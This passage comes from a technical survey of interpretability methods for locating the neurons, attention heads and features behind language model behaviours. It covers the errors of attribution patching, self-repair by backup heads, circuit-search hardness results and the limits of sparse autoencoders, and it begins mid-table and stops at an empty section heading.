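| Qwen2-7B, wrong to right | 1.46% | 11/168 | 6/117 | 4/48 | 1/3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, right to wrong | 2.63% | 38/38 | 14/14 | 7/7 | 17/17 |
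| Qwen2-1.5B, wrong to right | 0.42% | 3/23 | 3/20 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| GPT-J-6B, right to wrong | 4.06% | 298/398 | 168/263 | 106/111 | 24/24 |
| GPT-J-6B, wrong to right | 0.41% | 10/16 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 7/8 |
| All comparisons | 2.14% | 791/1,198 | 447/791 | 215/274 | 129/133 |

With about 2% of the ablations, the search found 97% of the strongest neurons but only 66% of all the relevant ones. Of the 407 neurons it missed, 344 were weak, with flip rates between 0.2 and 0.3.

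In the most successful comparison, on Qwen2-1.5B, the number of ablations was also reasonably close to the theoretical minimum. The search used about 1,130 ablations, equal to 2.63% of the 43,008 candidates. The counting bound for finding 38 neurons among that many candidates is about 440.

The search was much better at finding neurons whose ablation turns right answers wrong than neurons whose ablation turns wrong answers right. Across the three models, it found 77% of the relevant neurons in the first group, including all 89 of the strongest, but only 12% in the second. It missed four of the strongest neurons, all in the second group, so its overall detection rate of 97% for the strongest neurons overstates how well it did there.

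Sampling error cannot explain such a low figure. On Qwen2-7B, the search reaches a single neuron through a chain of about 13 groups, and each group's bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. Without masking, the chance of missing a given relevant neuron would therefore be at most about one third. The search missed 157 of 168, or 93%, so masking must have been common.

Sovrano and colleagues likewise conclude that removing a group of neurons can do little to correct a wrong answer, even when removing some of them individually has a clear effect. A likely reason is that removing one misleading neuron can correct an answer, but removing hundreds at once disrupts the calculation, so the answer stays wrong. Removing a larger group usually does more damage, so group ablation is much better suited to finding components that a behaviour depends on than components that hold it back.

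### Why strict error control discarded too little

The experiments did not meet the theorem's condition on error probabilities, because Sovrano and colleagues allowed a 5% error probability for each group, not for the whole search. They also tried dividing a fixed total error probability among all the groups, but the bounds became so loose that the search could rule out few groups.

Repeatedly splitting 43,008 candidates produces about 86,000 possible groups. If a researcher divides a total error probability of 5% equally among them, each group gets about 0.00006%, half of it for each kind of prompt. Even if an ablation flips none of the 64 prompts, the upper bound at that confidence level is 0.21, which is above the threshold of 0.2. The search could therefore never discard anything and would test every neuron.

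More prompts would solve this problem. With 200 prompts of each kind, the same strict rule could discard groups with observed flip rates of up to about 7%. But strict control protects only against sampling error, so it would not have recovered the neurons lost to masking.

### Recall within a gradient-based shortlist

Sovrano and colleagues first ranked components with EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching that adds up gradients at several points between two sets of activations. They then searched only the MLP outputs on the resulting shortlist, about 43,000 in the main arithmetic runs. The exhaustive tests covered the same shortlist, so a relevant neuron that EAP-IG had removed would be missing from both numbers in "120 of 160", and the true recall could be lower than 75%.

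The gradient-based ranking, EAP-IG, was very different from the exact one. On Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 neurons with the strongest measured effects were in two early layers. EAP-IG placed none of its top 50 in those layers and 37 in a single late layer. A shortlist of its top 50 would have missed at least 42 of the strongest neurons that the group search found.

A shortlist of 43,000 components was much safer, but its length still mattered. When the researchers lowered the limit to 25,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, the number of relevant neurons whose effects they could describe with a rule fell from 37 to 24. Raising the limit to 80,000 gave 34, so there was no sign that a longer list would find more.

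## Errors of gradient-based scans

Group tests do not use gradients, but Sovrano and colleagues first used a gradient-based ranking to shorten their list of components. If such a ranking places a relevant component too low, no later step can recover it, and more prompts may not help.

Attribution patching is biased, so a component's errors on different prompts may not average out to zero. In two models and three tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared each attention head's errors on one half of their calibration prompts with its errors on the other half. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.81, whereas independent noise would have given values near zero.

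### A guarantee from a bound on the error

Suppose the researcher knows a number ε such that every candidate's score is within ε of its true effect. A relevant candidate has a true effect of at least θ, so its score must be at least θ − ε. If the researcher keeps every candidate that scores θ − ε or more, the scan misses no relevant candidates. The shortlist also contains no candidate with a true effect below θ − 2ε. With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, for example, the cutoff is 0.07, and every candidate on the shortlist has a true effect of at least 0.04.

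The guarantee still holds when the score is an average of absolute estimates over many prompt pairs, as in the version that Kramár and colleagues use. On each pair, the exact effect is at most the estimate plus the error in absolute size, so

c(n) ≤ average |exact effect| ≤ score + average |error|

Therefore, ε only needs to limit each candidate's average error. The shortlist may then be longer, because it can include candidates whose effects cancel across prompts. The guarantee covers only the prompts in the scan, and extending it to other prompts requires a further margin for sampling error.

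This argument is much simpler than the sure screening theorem, and its only unknown is ε. But ε must be smaller than θ, or the cutoff is zero or less and the researcher discards nothing. This can be hard to achieve. For the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, Zhang and Wang give an exact effect of 0.765 and an estimated effect of 0.174. Any ε that covers every head must therefore be at least 0.59, and a scan with a lower θ could not discard any heads.

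One bad estimate has less effect if each candidate n has its own error limit ε(n) instead of sharing one limit with all the others. The researcher then keeps every candidate whose score plus ε(n) reaches the threshold θ. Both methods require a limit on errors that nobody has measured.

### Saturated attention

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. They combined their fixes in a method called AtP*, which was the starting point for the later work.

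The first cause is saturation. An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, then scores each key against the query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. When only one key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

Suppose the comparison gives 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting prompt. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. If the metric moves by one unit for each unit of weight, attribution patching underestimates the effect of this key by a factor of about 44. Swapping in the opposite direction, starting from −2 where the curve is steeper, would give an estimate of 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88.

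The repair recalculates the attention weights exactly after each swap and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it finds the full change of −0.88. Recalculating the weights for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. When Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings of attention components on a prompt about cities and countries, this repair produced most of the improvement.

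### Cancelling effects

The second cause is cancellation. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Every later layer takes this total as input, and the model converts the final total into its prediction. A component therefore affects the prediction both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can have opposite signs.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low.

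The repair, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01 as before. The score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 = 0.053, which is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

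Kramár and colleagues tested their explanation, that direct and indirect effects cancel, on the three neurons that GradDrop moved up most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its problem must have been something else, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

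Kramár et al. also argue that GradDrop is unlikely to leave a component whose effects cancel with a low score, but they do not prove it. They state that AtP* has no guarantee against false negatives. A later section describes the test they provide for the discarded components.

### The cost of finding every important component

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by their "cost of verified recall", the number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then verify candidates from the top of the list until the K components with the largest true effects have all been found. To identify those components, they tested every component exactly in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. This takes a lot of computation, so they used only three single prompt pairs and two larger sets, of 100 and 120 pairs.

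Attribution patching needed less compute than all the alternatives, including testing components in random order and several forms of group testing. The repairs reduced the compute further in many settings. The method was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, where the swap changes far more than one fact.

Kramár and colleagues also measured how much computation it takes to find 90% of the top K. For Pythia-12B, comparing these figures with those for 100% showed that AtP*'s false negatives were a small minority of the important components. Finding that minority can still take most of the computation. If 99 of the 100 strongest components are in the first 200 places of the ranking and the last is in 20,000th place, 90% recall takes at most 200 verifications and 100% recall takes 20,000. In practice, a researcher wouldn't know to stop there and would have to test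 every component to know that none had been missed.

GradDrop helped less on larger sets of prompts because cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompt. A component with a low estimate on one prompt pair could still get a high score from the others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for single prompt pairs. For larger sets, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Adding prompts can reduce errors specific to individual prompts, but not errors that recur across the task.

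### Curvature in the rest of the network

In 2026, Zhang and Wang took a more general approach. Let δ be the change in a component's activation. The error of attribution patching is then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. It describes how the gradient changes with the activation. For a single neuron, the first term is half the second derivative times the square of the change in activation. In the first section's example, a neuron moved from 2.0 to 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4, which gave an estimate of −0.6. If the second derivative is 0.2, the first term is ½ × 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.225, and the corrected estimate is −0.6 + 0.225 = −0.375.

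Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream, not from the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole network differed from the local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Downstream curvature also limits the 2024 repair for saturation, which calculates only the first step after the swap exactly.

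Their reliability score compares the first error term with the estimate itself:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

In the neuron example, the score is 0.225/0.6 = 0.375. Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that inaccurate.

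For a researcher worried about misses, the absolute size of the error matters more than a relative score. Suppose θ is 0.1. A component with an estimate of 0.08 and a first error term of 0.023 has a reliability score of 0.29, so it is not flagged, although the correction would lift it above θ. A component with an estimate of 0.001 and an error term of 0.002 has a score of 2 but is far below θ. Zhang and Wang recommend absolute bounds when estimates are close to zero.

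### The second-order correction

The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. The researcher can calculate Hδ, a Hessian-vector product, with one further backward pass per component, without writing out H. Zhang and Wang tested this on 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows five of the combinations. The last column gives the error when the swap is divided into five smaller steps and each step is corrected.

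| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the swap was so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, neither correction made much difference. If the error on the most important heads averaged about half the range of effects, a useful ε would be hard to obtain.

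The misranked GPT-2 head improved only partly, rising from 27th place to 12th. Its corrected estimate was 0.404, about half its true effect. The first error term contributed 0.23 to the original shortfall and the remainder contributed 0.36. The remainder is usually the smaller of the two, but it was larger in this case, where the scan went badly wrong.

The percentages in the table cover only the five most important heads. Across all the components tested in Pythia-410M, the median relative error was about 4% for both attention heads and neurons measured after their activation function, as in Kramár and colleagues' scan. The median was 35% for neurons measured before the activation function. For about 5,000 learned features in two layers of GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. This is encouraging for feature scans, but it comes from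 one task on a small model, and a few large effects can produce a high correlation even when smaller ones are badly ranked.

### Whether the error bound is a certificate

Zhang and Wang also derive a limit on the remainder. Suppose that between the start of the swap and any point along it, the Hessian changes by at most L₃ times the distance. Then

|remainder| ≤ L₃ × ‖δ‖³ / 6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Dividing the swap into K steps makes the limit K² times smaller. For a corrected estimate, this limit is exactly the ε(n) that the guarantee requires, provided the researcher knows L₃.

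L₃ was estimated by calculating Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each swap and taking the fastest change between neighbouring points. The resulting limit on the remainder was then compared with the actual remainder, known from exact tests. The limit held for 82.4% of 2,877 combinations of head and prompt on GPT-2 and 95.0% of 4,152 on Gemma-2-2B. It was often fairly loose, typically 3.4 times the actual remainder on GPT-2 and 7.6 times on Gemma.

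With a valid L₃, the limit could never fail, so each failure shows that the estimated constant was too small. This can easily happen, because the Hessian may change faster between the three points than its values at those points indicate, or in directions that the calculation did not cover. Zhang and Wang describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true constant, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. On GPT-2 the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated constant was also much larger than in the middle layers. A failed limit doesn't always cause a miss, since most remainders were tiny, but the researcher can't tell which failures matter without exact tests.

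A proven upper bound is hard to get. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no constant limits how fast the output of standard attention can change if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Along a single swap the inputs are limited, so a constant exists, but the researcher still has to calculate it. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), calculating such a constant is NP-hard even for a simple feed-forward network, so no efficient general method is known, and proven bounds tend to be far above the true value. These results concern how fast the output changes, whereas L₃ concerns how fast the curvature changes, which is unlikely to be easier to bound. Zhang and Wang do not offer a bound for the whole network, because the curvature terms can multiply from layer to layer. A valid but very loose L₃ would make ε larger than θ, and the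 researcher would have to keep the whole list.

Certificates exist for some smaller networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use verification software that calculates proven limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. This lets them certify that a chosen circuit stays within a stated tolerance of the full model everywhere in that region. They tested standard vision models from verification research, not language models. The certificates apply to whole circuits and don't cover the separate effects of discarded components.

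Activation patching gives a component's exact effect on one prompt pair in a single forward pass, so a bound on ε is useful only if it covers many candidates with less compute than testing them. Second-order methods do not yet achieve this. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact tests, although they batched the tests and ran the products one at a time.

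A researcher can calculate one product for all the components together, but each component's result then also includes its interactions with all the others. Zhang and colleagues used random signs to average the interactions out. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature. Just reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 (77²) random probes, more than the 1,152 products needed to calculate each head separately.

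### Correcting estimates with exact tests

Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes both Zhang and Wang, developed a method called Guided-AP that learns about the errors by measuring some of them. For a single prompt, it uses 256 exact tests per layer:

1. Run attribution patching and sort the layer's neurons by the absolute size of their estimates.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups and test 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group. This is the pilot.
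3. Add the pilot's median error to the estimate of every untested neuron.
4. Use the other 192 tests on the largest estimates outside the pilot.

Guided-AP works when many errors in a layer share the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, it reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on choosing a name, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. The baseline was to spend the same running time verifying the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the lower error brought no clear gain in finding them.

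Guided-AP chooses which neurons to verify by their original estimates, so the correction doesn't affect the choice. The pilot also uses 64 tests that would otherwise go to neurons at the top of the list. Verifying the top 256 neurons would find a relevant neuron ranked 230th, but Guided-AP would usually leave it untested.

Average error is also a poor measure of misses in general, because most neurons in a layer have little effect and their small errors dominate the average. For example, one method's estimates for all 14,336 neurons might be off by 0.001, while another method halves these errors but underestimates a single neuron by 0.5. The second method's average error is nearly 50% lower, but only the second is likely to miss an important neuron.

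In an experiment on attention heads, Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of their method that used curvature on earlier prompts to predict which heads attribution patching would misjudge most, and verified those heads on new prompts. In one setting on Qwen3-8B, the average error fell by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects also fell, from 99.2% to 97.0%. The variant tested the heads with the largest expected errors, which are not always the heads with large effects.

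They also tried to remove the bias itself by calculating each head's average error on 50 earlier prompts and adding it to the head's average estimate on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimates, where the errors were not typical. They did not establish an improvement in recall in either case.

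A researcher can use exact tests to estimate a typical error much more easily than the largest one, which ε has to cover. After testing 64 neurons chosen at random from a layer of 14,336, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 4.6% of the layer, or about 650 neurons, have errors larger than any in the sample. Verified candidates can't replace a random sample, because errors at the top of the list differ from those lower down. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the verified neurons to correct the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

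The researcher could instead measure ε on a few prompts by testing every component. Testing one layer of Gemma-2-9B on one prompt took between 53 and 125 seconds, so all 42 layers would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes per prompt. The largest error found would be a valid ε for the tested prompts but only a prediction for others, because errors are similar but not identical across prompts.

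## Components that single tests cannot reveal

Testing every candidate exactly would avoid all the errors of gradient-based scores, but it could still miss the components behind a behaviour. If components A and B can each do the same job, overwriting either one alone has no effect, so neither counts as relevant at any threshold θ. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to the idea of causation behind most interpretability methods, which treat something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. This systematically excludes causes that are each sufficient alone.

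### Self-repair in language models

The best-known example comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first mapped the attention heads behind this behaviour. It describes name mover heads, which copy the name to the output, and a group of backup heads, which do not normally copy it but start to if a researcher removes the name mover heads.

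In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well backups compensate for the removal of name movers. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original values, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

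Larger models also repair themselves. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) overwrote one layer at a time in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. When an attention layer in the middle of the model was overwritten, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP blocks that normally reduce the score of the leading answer and now reduced it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and that had earlier been proposed as an explanation for backups.

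With 70% repair, a layer that directly contributes 0.3 to the score has a measured effect of 0.09, below a θ of 0.1. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so the repair rate for single heads or neurons may be quite different.

### Finding backups by removing the primary components

Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant one. Any score based only on these measurements gives the two the same value, so more prompts or more accurate gradients would not help distinguish them.

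One way to find backup components is to test each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary components, and to rank candidates by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2, this ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for exact tests in the intact model and 67% for the best gradient-based score. Comparing gradient-based scores before and after the removal also gives 94%, so a researcher can look for backups with two scans that need little compute instead of one.

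The method works only if the researcher has already found the primary components. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests covering several mechanisms, the average rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the amount of repair it did was only 0.12.

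### Testing in both directions

Patching in the other direction, by restoring clean values in the contrasting run, can also reveal redundant components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared exact tests in both directions for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Restoring one of the name movers raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, but overwriting it lowered the margin by only 0.29. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored and between 15th and 128th when overwritten.

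Restoring heads one at a time misses others instead. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when overwritten, but only one did when restored, because their output is useless unless later heads also have the right inputs. Running both tests and keeping every candidate that ranks highly in either can still miss components. Suppose the behaviour needs C together with either A or B. Overwriting A has no effect because B is still there, and restoring A alone has no effect because C is missing.

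The missing information is in the interactions. For two components,

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B together) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the joint effect of any set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. For example, if A and B are redundant and the behaviour is worth 1, their joint effect is 1 and their separate effects are both 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A set of 20 components has more than a million interaction terms.

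Artificial benchmarks may not test how well a method handles interactions between components. The paper found practically no interaction between any single component and the rest of the network in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

### Witnesses

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so by the usual test her throw made no difference. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives.

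A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness. In a network, the witnesses are later components that the researcher keeps at their original values while overwriting an earlier one, so they cannot compensate for the change. Ordinary exact patching on GPT-2 gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup heads and only 0.14 for the name movers. Averaging over choices of witnesses reversed the order, giving 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads.

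Holding B at its original value while overwriting A reveals A's role only if B was originally inactive. If both were active and either is enough to produce the answer, B still produces it when A is overwritten, so the researcher has to overwrite both together.

The witness-integrated set effect (WISE) therefore uses sets of components as well as witnesses. Each draw overwrites one set, holds some later components fixed and lets everything else recompute. WISE is the average effect over many draws. Estimating it separately for every candidate would take too many runs in a large model.

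### JuntaLearner

In computer science, a junta is a function of many variables that depends on only a few of them. JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, tries to learn which few components a behaviour depends on:

1. Give every candidate a number that controls how often the search selects it. All the numbers start at zero.
2. Draw several sets of k candidates by adding random noise to the numbers and taking the k largest. If using witnesses, choose some later components at random to hold fixed.
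3. Overwrite each set and measure its joint effect on the same prompt pairs.
4. Use backpropagation to estimate how including each candidate would change the joint effect, and adjust the numbers to favour sets with larger effects.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, k falls from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.
6. Rank the candidates by their gradients over the whole run, with a limit on how much any one step can count.

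The large early sets can reveal effects that need several components, and the smaller ones help separate the members of a successful set. The number of model runs does not depend on the number of candidates. On Llama's slowest task, training took about 15 minutes, while testing every head exactly took 97. On the two smaller models, exact tests were faster.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared rankings on five tasks in each of three models. The table gives average scores over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones. "Removal" is the damage from overwriting the circuit, as a share of the damage from overwriting every head. "Retention" is the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact. "Specificity" is the removal score minus the average damage to other tasks.

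| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head tests | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient-based methods, but with one setting per model it was only about level with exact single-head tests. The first row looks better partly because it uses the best of at least 24 settings for each task. In all three models, starting with large sets gave better scores than using single heads throughout. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed as witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and the standard settings for all three models use no witnesses. The reversal of the name movers and backups is good evidence that compensation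 distorts single tests, but it doesn't show that witnesses improve a search.

JuntaLearner has no guarantee on recall, and its scores do not measure recall. A circuit can get a full score for removal even when it leaves out important heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that overwriting the 26 known heads of the name circuit lowered GPT-2's margin by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from overwriting all 144 heads. But overwriting only the other 118 heads still lowered the margin by 1.44.

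### Pairs, larger groups and parity

Testing every pair of candidates would find A and B. But a million candidates form about 500 billion pairs, and testing each on a single prompt pair would take 16 years at a thousand model runs a second. Testing every group of three would take about five million years.

Random sets become less useful as the group of redundant components grows. Suppose five heads in Llama can each do a job alone, so that overwriting any four has no effect. A random set of 142 heads, the size JuntaLearner starts with, contains a particular pair about once in 50 draws, but all five only about once in 20,000.

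Parity functions are the extreme case for methods that look for correlations. Suppose k components each hold 0 or 1 at random, and the model outputs "yes" if the number of ones is odd. With two components, A and B, the output is "yes" when they differ. Whatever the value of A, the output is "yes" half the time, so A alone is uncorrelated with the output, and so is B. In general, no group of fewer than k components carries any information about the output. With k = 5, even someone who knows four of the values can only guess.

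This also hides the components from some exact tests. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score for "yes" on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half, so the average effect is zero, much like the cancellation in Fan and Lv's regression example. Changing A on any one prompt still reverses the answer, so a researcher who averages absolute effects, or measures the score of the right answer instead of the score for "yes", would find every member of the parity with single tests.

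A parity is much harder to find from random observations, such as those a researcher gets by changing all the components at random. If there is no noise, each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs, so 50 observations will almost certainly leave only the right one. The difficulty is finding that pair without checking every possibility. With about as many observations as candidate components, a researcher can do this by solving the observations as linear equations.

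This method fails when the data are noisy, because solving the equations means adding many of them together, and the errors accumulate until the result is random. Standard methods for noisy parities are faster than trying every combination, but their running time still grows as a power of N, and that power increases with k. Improving a guess one component at a time does not work either, because a guess with four of the five right components predicts the answer no better than a guess with none.

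### The computational hardness of circuit discovery

Choosing the interventions carefully makes some searches easy. Suppose the behaviour disappears when the researcher overwrites all one million candidates. If the researcher overwrites them in a fixed order, there must be a point where overwriting one more candidate makes the behaviour disappear. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests. If five components can each do the job alone, and nothing else in the network matters, the search finds whichever of the five comes last in the order. Overwriting components one at a time would miss it, because the other four would still do the job. In a real network, though, the behaviour may disappear earlier because overwriting half a million components has disrupted everything else.

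The result is a circuit with at least one component that it cannot do without, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call a quasi-minimal circuit in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Confirming that no single component can be dropped takes more computation, because each one needs a separate test. Even then, the circuit may contain a group that could be dropped together, such as two components whose effects cancel.

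Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported a proof that understanding a network through its circuits remains computationally hard even after many practical obstacles are removed, and that it cannot be approximated efficiently either. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham later analysed many versions of circuit search in multilayer perceptrons and found that many are intractable, including some where the circuit is small.

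Marx (2017), in *Completely inapproximable monotone and antimonotone parameterized problems*, explains that this kind of hardness usually means there is probably no method much better than trying every set of k items, and the number of sets grows roughly as N^k. Marx's theorem is about finding the smallest set of inputs that switches on the output of a circuit of AND and OR gates. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method that stays efficient for small k can guarantee even a rough approximation. These circuits are monotone, meaning that switching on more inputs never switches the output off. Monotonicity would rule out the masking that made pooled ablation miss neurons, but it does not make the smallest set easy to find.

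These theorems describe the worst case, and the circuits in trained language models may be much easier to find. But a guarantee has to cover every network that its assumptions allow, so the assumptions must exclude the hard cases. For instance, a researcher could assume that no more than two components can each do the same job alone.

The smallest circuit is also the wrong target for someone worried about misses, because if A and B are redundant, it includes only one of them. Suppose a behaviour has 20 steps, and each step has its own pair of components, either of which can perform it. The behaviour then has 2²⁰ smallest circuits, or about a million, and each omits half of the 40 components.

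### Features missing from the candidate list

All these methods test only the components the researcher has listed, and what matters may not be on the list. For example, neurons may be the wrong unit to test. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. If overwriting a whole pattern has an effect of 0.5 and the pattern is spread evenly over 500 neurons, each neuron has an effect of about 0.001. With θ = 0.1, even an exact test of every neuron would miss the pattern.

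Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover these patterns, but their reconstructions are incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B explained about 85% of the variance in that layer's activations, leaving 15% outside any learned feature. A researcher can add this remainder to the list as one more candidate and overwrite it, which would show whether it matters but not what it contains.

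A good reconstruction does not prove that the features are right either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active in 6% of samples and others in only about three in a million. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

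The true features in a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues could not repeat this test on Gemma. Instead they trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

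The list also changes from one training run to another. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as shared if it closely matched one in a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of autoencoder, 2% of features were shared after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already almost as good as the reference's. For another type, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

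Paulo and Belrose found, in a study that Ghosh and colleagues discuss, that autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features if their random starting values differ. This may be less serious than it sounds, because in later work by Gerasimov and others, the unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction and fell within groups of directions that did recur between runs. The autoencoders may therefore be encoding the same information in different ways. Even so, a feature with a large effect in one list could be split into several weak ones in another.

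None of these omissions lowers recall, because recall is measured only over the candidates on the list. Suppose a behaviour depends on 1,000 features, the autoencoder has learned 80 of them, and the scan keeps 76. The scan's recall is 95%, but it has found only 7.6% of the features that matter. Testing every discarded candidate would raise recall to 100% but add only four features.

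## Checking the discarded candidates

A check of the discarded candidates can put an upper bound on how many relevant ones the scan missed, or on how large their effects are, without having to rely on the scan's scores. It cannot find features that are missing from the candidate list. The researcher can test a random sample of the discards one at a time, patch random subsets of them, or patch them all in one run.

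More work on the shortlist cannot replace checking the discarded candidates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that results from inside a shortlist give no useful bound on the number of relevant items outside it. Two shortlists can have the same scores and the same verified candidates even if one left out no relevant items and the other left out thousands.

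### Random samples

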